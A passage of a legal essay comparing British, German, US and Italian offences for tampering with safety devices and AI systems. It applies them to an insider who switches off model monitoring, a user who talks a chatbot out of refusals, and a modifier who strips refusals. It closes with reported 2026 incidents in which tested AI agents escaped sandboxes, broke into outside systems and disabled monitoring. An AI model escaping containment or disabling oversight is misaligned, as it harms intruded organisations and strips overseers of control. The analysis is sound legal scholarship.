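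The legal position in Britain is less certain for the user who gets a refused answer from a hosted chatbot by conversation alone. She uses a program and has it produce output, both of which count as access under section 17. The provider consents to her typing instructions. A prosecutor would apply Jack's test and argue that she knew the provider, if asked, would have refused permission to send a message designed to defeat the safeguards. The terms of service would help prove this. Her lawyer would rely on Keene's distinction, because her message was at most unwelcome and the chatbot went on serving everyone else, and would add that running the model is the same kind of access whatever she asks it. Her argument seems better, but neither judge was considering a machine meant to respond to whatever people write to it.

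In Germany she has a stronger defence. Section 202a protects data behind some form of access control, and an answer the model has not yet generated is hard to describe as specially secured. As in the United States, the result could change if she extracted another customer's files, or perhaps the provider's hidden instructions to the model. After Modern Solution, a German court might accept that even a fairly weak control secured those files or instructions.

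## Offences of disabling safety devices in factories, vehicles and nuclear plants

Offences of disabling safety devices protect the people a machine could hurt, so it usually makes no difference whether the owner agreed. A factory owner, for example, cannot authorise a worker to take the guard off a saw. Computer-misuse law instead protects the owner's control over the machine, so a person who changes a server with its owner's agreement commits no offence under that law, however dangerous the result.

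Two British and two American laws of this kind identify the protected device in different ways.

| Law | Protected device | Forbidden act | Mental element | Must the prosecution prove danger? | Does the owner's consent excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work Act, section 8 | Anything provided for health, safety or welfare under a statutory duty | Interfering with it or misusing it | Intention or recklessness | No | No |
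| Rules on contained use of genetically modified organisms | The barriers that the rules and the laboratory's risk assessment require | Failing to apply them | None | No | No; the duty usually falls on the owner |
| Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. § 7413(c)(2)(C) | A monitoring device or method "required to be maintained or followed" | Falsifying it, tampering with it, making it inaccurate or failing to install it | Knowledge | No | No |
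| Nuclear sabotage, 42 U.S.C. § 2284(b) | The machinery, components or controls of a listed nuclear facility | Tampering or unauthorised use that interrupts normal operation | Knowledge | No, but there must be an interruption | Yes for use; unclear for tampering |

### Safety equipment and laboratory barriers in Britain

Section 8 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* forbids anyone to intentionally or recklessly interfere with or misuse anything provided for health, safety or welfare under safety legislation. A worker who removes the guard from a saw commits the offence even if nobody goes near the saw. Designing Buildings' *Health and safety at work etc act 1974*, a construction-industry guide, gives the maximum sentence for breaches of the Act as two years in prison.

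The offence of tampering with a car's brakes applies only to someone who acts "without lawful authority or reasonable cause", but section 8 has no such condition. A fitter who takes the guard off a saw to repair it therefore has no express defence. She has to rely on a court holding that proper maintenance is not interference, as it presumably would.

The equipment must be there for safety, and the employer must have provided it under a statutory duty. The second condition is easier to meet than it looks because the Act itself imposes very general duties. Employers must protect their staff so far as is reasonably practicable, and section 4 extends protection to non-employees who use the premises for work. So a new kind of guard can qualify even if no regulation mentions it. But a worker may have to guess whether a sensor is there to protect people or to catch faulty products.

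The *Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* are much more specific. They apply to work in which physical, chemical or biological barriers limit an organism's contact with people and the environment. Before starting, the laboratory must assess the risks. For work with micro-organisms, it must also assign the activity to one of four classes. Each class has a matching containment level, and the regulations list the measures required at each level. For example, a class 4 laboratory must have an airlock at the entrance, which a class 1 laboratory does not need. The riskiest work cannot begin without the regulator's consent.

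The duty to contain is therefore written down before anyone can breach it. If an inspector finds no airlock in a class 4 laboratory, the prosecution need not prove that an organism escaped or that anyone meant to release it. A technician who props an airlock open has probably breached section 8 too, because the laboratory provided the airlock under health and safety regulations.

### Nuclear plants

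American law protects nuclear plants with much heavier penalties. The U.S. Code's *Sabotage of nuclear facilities or fuel* makes it an offence to knowingly destroy or physically damage a listed facility or its fuel, and a separate offence to knowingly interrupt a facility's normal operation through unauthorised use of, or tampering with, its "machinery, components, or controls". Each carries up to 20 years in prison, or up to life if someone dies. In 2005 Congress replaced the words "intentionally and willfully" with "knowingly". An employee who tampers with the controls only to get a night off has the required state of mind if he knows that this will shut down the reactor.

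The list mostly covers facilities that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses or certifies, but it also includes the sites that activate emergency warning systems. The Commission can add other property that it regulates if it determines, by order or regulation made before the offence, that the property is significant to public health and safety or to national defence. The prosecution has to prove potential danger only for facilities under construction, by showing that the damage could affect public health and safety once the plant is running.

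The tampering offence has a gap where an employee disables a safety system without damaging it or interrupting normal operation. If he disconnects a backup alarm and the reactor runs as before, the prosecution would have to charge an attempt and prove that he was trying to interrupt operation. The wording fits a saboteur who wants to stop a plant better than an employee who wants to keep it running without a safety system. An insider who switches off a model's monitoring is like that employee, because he wants the model to keep running.

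### The diesel prosecutions

The Clean Air Act offence protects monitors directly. The dispute over diesel trucks shows that its scope can depend heavily on how "monitor" is defined.

The monitoring offence is in Title I of the Clean Air Act, which regulates factories and power stations. Vehicles fall under Title II. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, doubled for a repeat offender, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's list *Criminal Provisions Clean Air Act*. The agency had historically used the offence against owners of factories and power stations, for example for testing emissions under abnormal operating conditions, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *US EPA and DOJ Bring Criminal Prosecution for Tampering* (2018).

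To save money on fuel and repairs, many owners of diesel trucks pay a workshop to remove or block the pollution controls, which the trade calls "deleting". The truck's onboard diagnostic system then detects a fault, turns on the check-engine light and may limit the truck to as little as 5 miles an hour. To prevent this, the workshop reprograms the software to accept the change, which is called "tuning". CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* cites an EPA study which found that owners had removed the controls from some 550,000 diesel pickups in a decade, causing 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides.

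Deleting causes the pollution, but it is only a civil violation. The U.S. Code's civil ban for vehicles covers "any device or element of design" installed to comply with the vehicle rules, a category far wider than monitoring devices. Prosecutors who wanted a criminal conviction therefore charged the tuning, arguing that the diagnostic system was a monitoring device that the Act required someone to maintain.

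Tracy Coiteux co-owned a small workshop in Washington state with her husband. Her lawyers say in the *Appellant's Opening Brief* (Bourelly, George and colleagues, 2025) that she kept the books and helped to install tunes but never deleted a vehicle herself. She went to trial in 2024 on one count of conspiracy and eleven of tampering. The judge told the jury that an OBD is a monitoring device "required to be maintained" under the Act, which left little to dispute except what she had done and known. The jury convicted her on every count, and she received four years' probation and a $10,000 penalty.

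On appeal, her lawyers argued that the Act requires manufacturers to install diagnostic systems and some states to inspect them, but requires nobody to maintain them. The trial judge had left out "maintained" when stating the test for liability. The EPA's own list also omits it, describing a device "required by CAA". But according to an internal EPA memo that CBS News reviewed, the law requires maintenance in "multiple respects", because Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use and not just when new.

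The government can also argue from the wording, since the same offence covers a person who "fails to install" a monitoring device that is "required to be maintained". Nobody can service a device that was never installed, so "maintained" may mean only that the device must be in place. But that reading is an awkward basis for a felony, and courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

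Coiteux's lawyers also argued that an OBD is not a monitoring device, since it reports faults and does not measure emissions. This argument is weaker, because a device can evidently be a monitor without measuring emissions. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025), an analysis by a law firm sympathetic to her appeal, mentions factory monitors that measure only indirect signs, such as the pressure across a scrubber that cleans the exhaust gas.

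Arnold & Porter's better argument rests on the purpose of the offence. A factory owner has to keep emissions within limits, and regulators use the monitor's readings to check that he has, so falsifying them is close to lying to the government. A truck owner has no comparable duty, and the diagnostic system mainly warns the driver. The firm also finds it odd that Congress would criminalise silencing the warning but not removing the pollution controls. According to Coiteux's lawyers, the EPA's own agent accepted at her trial that a delete without a tune is not a crime.

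Fair notice was another ground of appeal. A 1993 EPA memo stated that prosecutors could not bring criminal charges for tampering by repair shops, and her lawyers say that position changed in about 2020. Sidley's briefing shows that the EPA was already using the new theory in 2018. An EPA fact sheet for the parts trade, which lists penalties as of January 2020, warned that tampering with a required monitoring device is a crime. Neither document makes clear to a mechanic why a truck's software counts as such a device.

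### The change of course in 2026

On 21 January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicle diagnostics. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026), its public reasons were "sound enforcement principles", efficient use of resources and avoiding "overcriminalization". In giving these reasons, the department did not concede that it had lacked the power to bring such charges.

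The department's reasoning went further in an internal memo. CBS News reports that the memo, by Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, ordered prosecutors to drop pending cases on the theory that tampering of this kind is only a civil violation under the Act. Coiteux's lawyers had argued the same. Andy Mergen, a former appellate lawyer at the department, called the memo "essentially a confession of error" and doubted that officials had followed the usual rigorous process. The memo was still unpublished on 4 February, when the law firm VNF wrote *Important Legal and Policy Developments Continue to Reshape Compliance* (2026).

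No appeals court decided who was right. NACDL's *United States v. Coiteux et al*, a case record kept by an association of defence lawyers, shows that the government asked the Ninth Circuit to return the case so that it could drop the charges. The trial judge granted the government's motion to dismiss on 2 March in an *Order of Dismissal* (2026). The dismissal was "with prejudice", so prosecutors cannot bring those charges against Coiteux again, but it sets no precedent for anyone else. At least two other federal trial courts had accepted the government's reading. 12 Volt News' *SEMA Applauds Rescaling of Federal Enforcement for Emissions Tampering* (2026) reports a trade association's warning that a later administration may prosecute, because the time limits for charges outlast a presidential term.

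Those already convicted benefited too. Sidley (2026) obtained an early end to probation for Rudy's Performance Parts and relief from its unpaid criminal fines. On 3 July President Trump pardoned nine people (Guillén, 2026, *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*). They included Aaron Rudolf, whose case involved the sale or installation of more than 250,000 "defeat devices", products that disable pollution controls, and Tim Clancy, convicted over at least 13 vehicles operated by his own logistics company. Trump described the conduct as "fixing their car". Clancy's case shows especially clearly how anti-tampering law differs from computer-misuse law. Nobody broke into his company's trucks, so a computer-misuse charge would have made no sense, but the people who breathed the exhaust had never agreed to the change.

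Civil penalties remain, and VNF puts them at up to $5,911 per vehicle or device. In one case, prosecutors planned to drop the Clean Air Act charges but keep smuggling charges based on the same civil violations.

### Defining the protected device

The central dispute in Coiteux's appeal was over the device, because the offence protected devices that another part of the Act required someone to maintain, and that part imposed no clear duty for trucks. An AI offence limited to monitoring "required by law" could fail in the same way, and it would protect nothing in a country with no such requirement. An offence protecting every safety control would avoid that problem but could cover even a spam filter.

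The nuclear and laboratory rules avoid most of this uncertainty by settling the matter in advance. For AI, a regulator could list the facilities that need protection, or a developer could record its containment measures before running a dangerous model. The second method is easier to keep up to date, but a developer could include so few measures that its employees would have little to breach. The laboratory rules guard against that by setting minimum measures for each class of risk. For its 2026 AI offence, Italy already had an older model available in Article 437 of its criminal code, which concerns workplace safety devices.

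A law that applies even when the owner gives permission must also allow maintenance. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) describes EPA guidance from February 2026 that lets people take an off-road diesel engine out of its approved configuration to repair it, provided they restore it before the engine returns to service. The same rule would protect an engineer who switches off monitoring while a model is idle and turns it back on before the model runs.

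Section 8 of the British Act might already apply to the insider who switches off monitoring and opens a blocked connection without approval. The Act requires employers to protect outsiders as well as staff from health and safety risks. If a developer isolated and monitored a model because it could disable hospital equipment, a prosecutor could argue that both controls were safety equipment provided under that duty. The argument would be novel, and it would fail if the developer had introduced the controls only to protect its trade secrets. But if a court accepted it, the insider's full access rights would be irrelevant, and the court would not need to decide whether opening the connection "impaired" anything. His manager's approval would not excuse him either, although it would normally defeat a charge under the Computer Misuse Act.

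The modifier, who removes the refusals from a downloaded model on his own computer, is like a truck owner who tunes his own truck. Safety law can reach people who alter their own property, but only if it protects the part they alter, and none of these four laws clearly protects a model's trained refusals. For much the same reason, they don't clearly cover the user who talks a hosted chatbot out of a refusal. They also fit the intruder poorly, because she can copy the weights without disabling any safety device.

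The laboratory rules are the most useful comparison for the unaided agent, which leaves its test environment without human help. When a microbe escapes, inspectors can compare the barriers in place with those that the rules and the risk assessment required, and prosecute the laboratory if any were missing. They do not need to show that anyone helped the microbe escape. If the laboratory had applied every required measure and the microbe still escaped, there may be no offence.

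## Italy's offence of altering high-risk AI systems

Since 30 September 2026, anyone who endangers life or safety by altering a high-risk AI system in Italy has faced two to six years in prison under Article 437-bis of the Criminal Code. The article also applies to people who fail to give such systems safety measures or human oversight. It is the fullest existing attempt to criminalise tampering with AI. Like safety laws for factories and laboratories, it applies regardless of who owns the system. But "high-risk" is a category of EU law, and it probably excludes an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in a developer's test environment.

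### The workplace offence behind it

Article 437, the provision just before it in the code, punishes anyone who intentionally fails to install equipment, devices or signals meant to prevent disasters or workplace accidents, or who removes or damages them. The sentence is six months to five years in prison, or three to ten years if a disaster or accident follows. As with its British counterpart, the offence does not require anyone to be hurt, and the factory owner's agreement is not a defence.

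The government's explanatory report, published in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), cites the structural similarity of the new Article 437-bis to Article 437 as a reason for its place in the code. The comparison holds for omissions, since failing to install monitoring on an AI system is much like failing to install a guard. But Article 437 also covers removing the guard, while Article 437-bis does not mention removal. Its second paragraph instead covers altering the AI system. If someone removes a safety measure that a colleague properly installed, the prosecution has to describe this as either "omitting" the measure or "altering" the system.

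### The four paragraphs

Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) sets out the four offences in the final text, Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026.

The first concerns people who omit human oversight or the technical safety measures prescribed for designing, training, producing or marketing a high-risk system. The technical measures must be suitable for preventing malfunctions or alterations. According to Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), oversight measures must let a person monitor the system, recognise anomalies and unexpected results, and step in or stop it when necessary. These oversight measures resemble the monitoring and shutdown controls that developers use for containment.

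The second paragraph sets out the alteration offence. It applies "unless the conduct is a more serious offence", so someone who deliberately killed a patient by altering a medical system would face a murder charge instead.

The third paragraph extends the first to gross negligence, with a lower sentence. It does not extend the second, so a careless alteration is not a crime under this article. The government took the idea from a rule on the liability of medical staff. It cited proportionality, saying that technical standards for AI change quickly and that it wanted to punish only glaring breaches.

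The fourth applies to professional users, such as a hospital or a city traffic department, who intentionally omit human oversight.

In all four cases, the conduct must create a danger. The sentence depends on what was endangered, and the government changed one of the distinctions in its June draft before issuing the final text.

| Paragraph | Conduct | Mental element | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
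| 1 | Omitting safety measures or human oversight | Intention | 1–5 years for danger to an individual's life or safety; 2–8 for danger to public safety or state security | 1–5 years for danger to life or to individual or public safety; 2–8 for danger to state security |
| 2 | Altering a high-risk system | Intention | 2–6 years or 3–10 years, divided in the same way | 2–6 years or 3–10 years, divided in the same way |
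| 3 | The omissions in paragraph 1 | Gross negligence | Sentence reduced by between a sixth and a third | Same reduction |
| 4 | Omitting human oversight as a professional user | Intention | No separate paragraph; paragraph 1 covered professional users | Separate offence |

The new dividing line greatly affects the maximum sentence in the worst cases. If someone altered the system that runs a city's traffic lights and endangered thousands of drivers, the maximum under the June draft would have been ten years, because public safety was at stake. It is six years under the final text, unless the prosecution can show a danger to the state itself.

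Professional users benefited even more from the change. In the June draft they came under the first paragraph, so gross negligence was enough to convict them. Now a traffic manager who carelessly leaves the control room empty commits no offence under Article 437-bis, but he does commit one if he leaves it empty on purpose and someone is endangered.

### Must the danger be "concrete"?

Italian lawyers distinguish concrete danger, which the prosecution must prove in each case, from abstract danger, which the legislature presumes whenever someone does the forbidden act. Article 437-bis was first conceived as an offence of concrete danger. Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* (2026) explains that parliament authorised the offence in Law 132 of 2025, which required omissions causing "concrete danger". The explanatory report used the same phrase. Key4biz's *Deepfake, sanzioni per le aziende* reports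 that the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, also used it when he presented the draft.

The adjective is missing from the final text. The clauses on danger quoted in Libero.it's *Arriva il reato di intelligenza artificiale insicura* (2026) refer simply to "danger" to life or safety and "a danger" to state security.

I doubt that a prosecutor could successfully argue that a weaker kind of danger is now enough. The danger must still result from the omission or alteration, so the prosecutor has to prove it and a court cannot presume it. The government also issued the decree under power delegated by parliament, and Article 76 of the Italian Constitution confines such decrees to the criteria that parliament sets. A court that dropped the requirement of concrete danger would be reading the decree in a way that parliament had not authorised. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*,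 which discusses the final version, still classifies the offence as one of concrete danger and expects rigorous proof that the omission or alteration caused the danger.

In Open's example of an AI system that controls traffic lights, the offence does not require an accident. But an engineer who altered the system during a shutdown and restored it before the lights came back on would have endangered nobody. It would be hard to tell whether a model that ran unmonitored for a night had endangered anyone.

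### Outsiders and insiders

The government wrote the alteration paragraph to cover outsiders. The Senato della Repubblica document describes the target as someone who changes how a system functions without lawful control of it. The document calls the paragraph a closing provision against gaps in the law. According to the document, it would be illogical to punish a developer for failing to prevent an alteration but not the outsider who made it. The higher sentence reflects the difference between actively causing the danger and failing to prevent it.

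The final wording has no such limit. Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili* (2026), which follows the enacted text closely, describes the offence as applying to "anyone who alters" high-risk AI systems. The article's heading refers to "unlawful alteration", but the offence doesn't mention permission or control. Read literally, it covers an employee with full access rights as well as a stranger.

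An insider's lawyer would point to the explanatory report, and to the enabling law's instruction that the rules on liability take account of a person's actual control over the system. The lawyer would argue that an insider with lawful control can be charged only under the first paragraph, if at all. A prosecutor could reply that the report is not part of the law and that, as in the English *Stanford* case, the technical ability to change a system is not the same as control of it. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger to me. Otherwise, an employee who sabotaged a hospital's AI system from his desk might escape a charge that would send an outsider to prison for the same act.

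A defendant's better argument may be that the government had no mandate to create the alteration paragraph. Agenda Digitale's account of the enabling law shows that parliament asked for offences centred on the failure to adopt or update safety measures, and altering a system is an act, not an omission. The government presented the paragraph as the natural completion of the first one, and it can also point to a broader clause in the enabling law about the unlawful creation and use of AI systems. But a person who alters somebody else's system is neither creating it nor, in the usual sense, using it. A court with serious doubts could ask the Constitutional Court whether the government had exceeded its mandate. The criminal lawyer Picotti (2025) had already criticised the enabling law on a related point, warning that it would lead to new offences "without clear guiding criteria".

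### What counts as altering

While the draft decree was before parliament, Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI, objected that neither the decree nor the EU's 2024 AI Act defines "alteration". In its submission to two committees of the Chamber of Deputies, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act* (2026), the company said the word could cover software updates, changes to a model and testing, all of which are necessary for safety.

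The mental element resolves much of this complaint. Because danger is part of the offence, a person commits it intentionally only if they intend the danger or at least foresee and accept it. An engineer who installs an update honestly believing it is safe does neither, even if the update later makes a system dangerous. Meta's objection is stronger for deliberate safety tests, where engineers may knowingly push a system into dangerous behaviour. Engineers are protected if they run these tests where nobody can be hurt, but the offence contains no separate exception for safety testing.

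Open offers a narrower reading of the word, as intervening on a system that was originally "sound" and changing how it works. Law 132, as reproduced by BioDiritto (2025), points towards a more detailed one. It calls for security controls against attempts to alter a system's use, expected behaviour, performance or security settings. If a court borrowed that list, changing a security setting would be enough, without proof that the system performed worse. That would avoid the British argument over whether opening a blocked network connection "impairs" anything.

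One difficulty with the list is that it leaves unclear where a system ends. A traffic-light system may run on one server while a separate program monitors it from another. Switching off the monitoring program does not change the traffic-light software, so a defendant could argue that he altered the monitoring and not the system. Article 437 would avoid this argument because it protects safety devices directly.

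The other difficulty is that people can change what a system does without changing the system itself. If someone feeds false sensor readings to the traffic lights, the software may turn two crossing roads green at once even though it is working perfectly. That person has altered the system's behaviour in the sense of Law 132, but on Open's reading has not intervened on the system. A prompt that gets a chatbot past its safeguards raises the same question, though the danger is usually much harder to prove.

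Meta wanted the decree to use the AI Act's term "substantial modification" instead. Broadly, this is a change after release that the developer's original safety assessment did not foresee, and that affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. That test would protect planned updates and give courts a written record to compare the change with. It would also tie the offence to an assessment that many developers have not yet had to make.

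### High-risk systems and frontier models

The Criminal Code does not define high-risk AI, so courts have to use Article 6 of the AI Act. Rinaldini (2026) describes the article's two grounds for classifying a system as high-risk in *Intelligenza artificiale*, an analysis of the June draft. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent safety assessment under listed EU laws, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, essential services, policing and the courts. A system listed there is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, unless it profiles people.

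The classification depends on what the system is for. Open reports a European Commission example in which a system that monitors traffic and automatically controls the lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses traffic flows is not. Rinaldini stresses that lawyers have to examine each system's intended purpose and actual use rather than rely on the company's sector alone.

A frontier model in a test environment fits this scheme badly. Its developer may intend it to write code, answer questions and do research, none of which is a listed use in itself. The AI Act has a separate category for such models, general-purpose models with systemic risk, but Article 437-bis does not use it. The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

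A prosecutor could argue that the research exclusion does not apply to Article 437-bis, because the Criminal Code borrows the AI Act's definition of high-risk but not the limits on the regulation's scope. She could add that the article's first paragraph expressly mentions design and training, which normally happen before release, so the Italian government can hardly have meant to ignore everything that happens in a laboratory. The argument might work for a system being built to control a power grid, since its purpose is already fixed. Even then, the words "design and training" do not require this reading, because they could refer to a measure that a developer leaves out in the laboratory and whose absence causes danger only after release. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not help the prosecutor in a case about a general-purpose model with no high-risk purpose.

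The offence requires both a high-risk system and a danger to safety, so it works best for AI built into machines, medical devices and infrastructure. Recruitment software is high-risk because it can damage people's rights, but altering it will rarely endanger anyone's life. A model that could attack hospitals' computers might endanger many lives and still fall outside the high-risk category, because its developer never intended it for that purpose.

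The timing of the EU rules further complicates the first paragraph, which concerns measures "prescribed" for high-risk systems. Meta pointed out that the corresponding duties would not apply until 2 December 2027, and that no guidelines or codes of conduct were yet available. If the AI Act's requirements do not yet bind anyone, a developer accused of omitting a measure can argue that no law prescribed it. Other safety laws may prescribe such measures for a medical device, but probably not for many of the systems in Annex III.

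The delay affects the alteration paragraph less because that paragraph does not refer to any prescribed measure. A defendant could still argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. I think a criminal code may use a definition before the duties attached to it begin, but the principle that criminal law must be clear in advance gives the defendant a respectable case until December 2027.

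### The other objections

Meta objected mainly that engineers and compliance staff could face prison for choosing safety measures that a judge later found unsuitable. The draft referred to no technical standard and contained no safe harbour (a rule that protects people who follow specified steps). A developer could therefore satisfy the AI Act, obtain certification and still face prosecution. Meta concluded that the offence breached the constitutional requirement of certainty in criminal law.

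Meta had an obvious interest in a weaker law, and some of its submission overstates the problem. It gave the penalty for endangering life or safety as three to ten years, but the draft applied that range to altering a system and endangering public safety or the state. It also complained that developers would answer for alterations by third parties, but the second paragraph punishes the person who makes the alteration. A developer risks punishment only for omitting a measure under the first paragraph. Meta is right, however, that "suitable" measures are hard to identify in advance, especially before the European standards are available.

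Meta's argument from EU law is weaker. It said that the AI Act relies on administrative fines and does not direct member states towards criminal penalties, and it cited Denmark as the only other country with criminal provisions, which were limited to fines. But Meta also accepted in its submission that member states have discretion in criminal matters. Its practical objection still stands, because a company could lawfully offer a system in 26 member states and be prosecuted for it in Italy.

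Nordio defended the offence by arguing that, because criminal law is not retroactive, legislators have to anticipate the harm that new technology will let people do. This justifies creating an offence early but does little to show how precise it should be. An imprecise offence may leave people as unable to foresee what is forbidden as a retroactive one would.

Rinaldini is more favourable to the draft. She approves that it did not criminalise every breach of the AI Act, but worries that courts could interpret gross negligence so broadly that developers would be liable for almost any serious technical error. Before the draft appeared, Maiello (2025) raised a related concern, asking whether heavy use of AI in healthcare might lead to a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose treatments partly to protect themselves from prosecution. The final text should reduce that risk for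 doctors who only use AI systems, because the fourth paragraph applies to them only if they intentionally omit oversight.

This change also partly meets Meta's request that liability depend on each person's role. The developers got no safe harbour and remain liable for gross negligence.

### When the company is liable

Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 makes Italian companies liable for certain crimes that their managers or staff commit in the company's interest or to its advantage. A new Article 25-vicies adds the Article 437-bis offence to those crimes, with a financial penalty of 600 to 1,000 "quotas". A court sets the value of each quota between about €258 and €1,549, so the total ranges from roughly €155,000 to €1.55 million, which is very little money for a leading AI developer.

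The accompanying bans may worry a company more. A court can suspend or revoke its licences, exclude it from public contracts and subsidies, and forbid it to advertise. The government left out a ban on carrying on the business, which it considered disproportionate. Meta reasonably objected to the advertising ban, since advertising has no obvious connection with a missing safety measure.

Saving money can count as an advantage. Studio Cataldi mentions lower spending on safety checks and staff, and getting a product to market sooner. On that reasoning, an employer might be liable along with an employee who switched off the oversight of a high-risk system to meet a deadline, but the employer would not be liable if the employee did it to sell the system to a rival.

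Rinaldini notes that a company can be liable even if prosecutors never identify the individual who committed the offence. This could be useful with AI, because different teams or firms may design, configure and supervise a system. But Decree 231 protects a company that adopted and effectively applied a suitable system of internal controls before the offence. This protection resembles the safe harbour that Meta wanted, but it does not extend to the company's engineers.

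### Applying the offence to the five situations

Article 437-bis does not apply to an intruder who copies the weights of an unreleased model without altering anything, however dangerous the model might be in her hands. Prosecutors would have to rely on Italy's ordinary hacking offence.

The insider, who switches off monitoring and opens a blocked connection in a test environment, escapes liability mainly because the model there is probably not high-risk. His conduct otherwise fits the alteration paragraph fairly well. If he did the same to a system controlling a city's water supply, opening the connection would change its security settings, and having a password would not be a defence. The prosecution would still have to prove that he endangered someone and at least accepted the danger. If the city employed him to supervise the system, the fourth paragraph might also apply.

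A user who prompts a hosted chatbot into answering a request it would normally refuse has two good defences. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk, and her conversation does not change the system for anyone else. Her defence could be weaker if she manipulated an AI system that dispatches ambulances, because a court that defined alteration by the system's behaviour might find that a prompt was enough to alter it.

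The modifier removes the refusals from a downloaded model on his own computer. In everyday language he has altered it more clearly than anyone else, and the offence does not mention ownership or permission, so owning the computer would not protect him. He falls outside the offence because it is limited to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model on a home computer has none of the purposes listed as high-risk. If he then built the modified model into a medical device and sold it, he would be putting a high-risk system on the market, and the first paragraph could apply to any safety measure he left out.

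The first and third paragraphs of Article 437-bis are relevant to an agent that leaves its test environment without human help, because they do not require anyone to have tampered with the system. A developer who omitted a measure suitable for preventing malfunctions could be liable for the resulting danger, even if the omission was grossly negligent rather than intentional. The laboratory rules take the same approach to an escaped microbe, except that Italian law requires fault and actual danger. But an agent that breaks out of a frontier developer's test environment will usually be a general-purpose model, in which case Article 437-bis does not apply to the developer.

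## When the AI system breaks out by itself: the 2026 incidents and the bills that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Computer-misuse law applies to people and companies, and their liability depends mostly on what they intended or knew. A prosecutor would therefore focus less on how the agents got out than on what people at OpenAI had done beforehand.

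### What the developers had done and known

OpenAI gave the agents 898 real software flaws and asked them to turn each into a working attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The agents ran on two models that OpenAI rated highly capable, an internal version of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but OpenAI let many of them share an internal service that it had misconfigured. On 9 July the agents used that service to reach the internet, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

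OpenAI accepts that it had loosened the restrictions for the test, and describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). According to KQED, they were told to hack but not to break into another company's servers. The people who lowered the safeguards were entitled to do so, so nobody had tampered with the models. Any fault must lie in how OpenAI designed and supervised a test it was entitled to run.

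OpenAI also had some warning. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported in August that, by the company's own account, the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several signs that models were escaping their test environments, and failed to act on them. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI then contacted it as a concerned customer, and did not announce until five days later that the agents were its own. The delay is good evidence that nobody at OpenAI had planned the attack or was monitoring the agents.

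After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that several of its models had broken into the live systems of three organisations during security evaluations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models that they had no internet access. On that account, Anthropic's staff believed the environments were isolated, whereas OpenAI's staff had knowingly left a restricted link to the outside.

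The California lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's agents had already reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Zaměstnance OpenAI obvinili z pokusu odposlouchávat vedení* mentions an illegal entry into a health database, for which OpenAI's head of strategy, Jason Kwon, apologised. ČT24 writes that the agent broke the law, but a criminal court could not adopt that wording.

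The agents have interfered with containment measures too. OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An administrator who did that without approval could be charged with intentional damage, but when software does it, prosecutors have to find a person responsible.

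### Investigations and lawsuits

Most of the official response has been civil.

| Who | Latest step | Legal basis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama's attorney general | Subpoena to OpenAI, 24 August | Consumer protection | Civil |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit group | Lawsuit against OpenAI | California's computer-fraud and unfair-competition laws | Civil |
| Florida's attorney general | Lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Consumer protection | Civil |
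| California's attorney general | Lawsuit against OpenAI, 16 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Civil |
| Arizona's attorney general | Investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies, announced 18 November | State law, not specified | Criminal |

The Arizona investigation concerns an "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", not Hugging Face. NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* cautions that the investigation will not necessarily lead to charges. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported that the FBI declined to comment in July. Hugging Face did not sue, and it worked with OpenAI to repair the damage.

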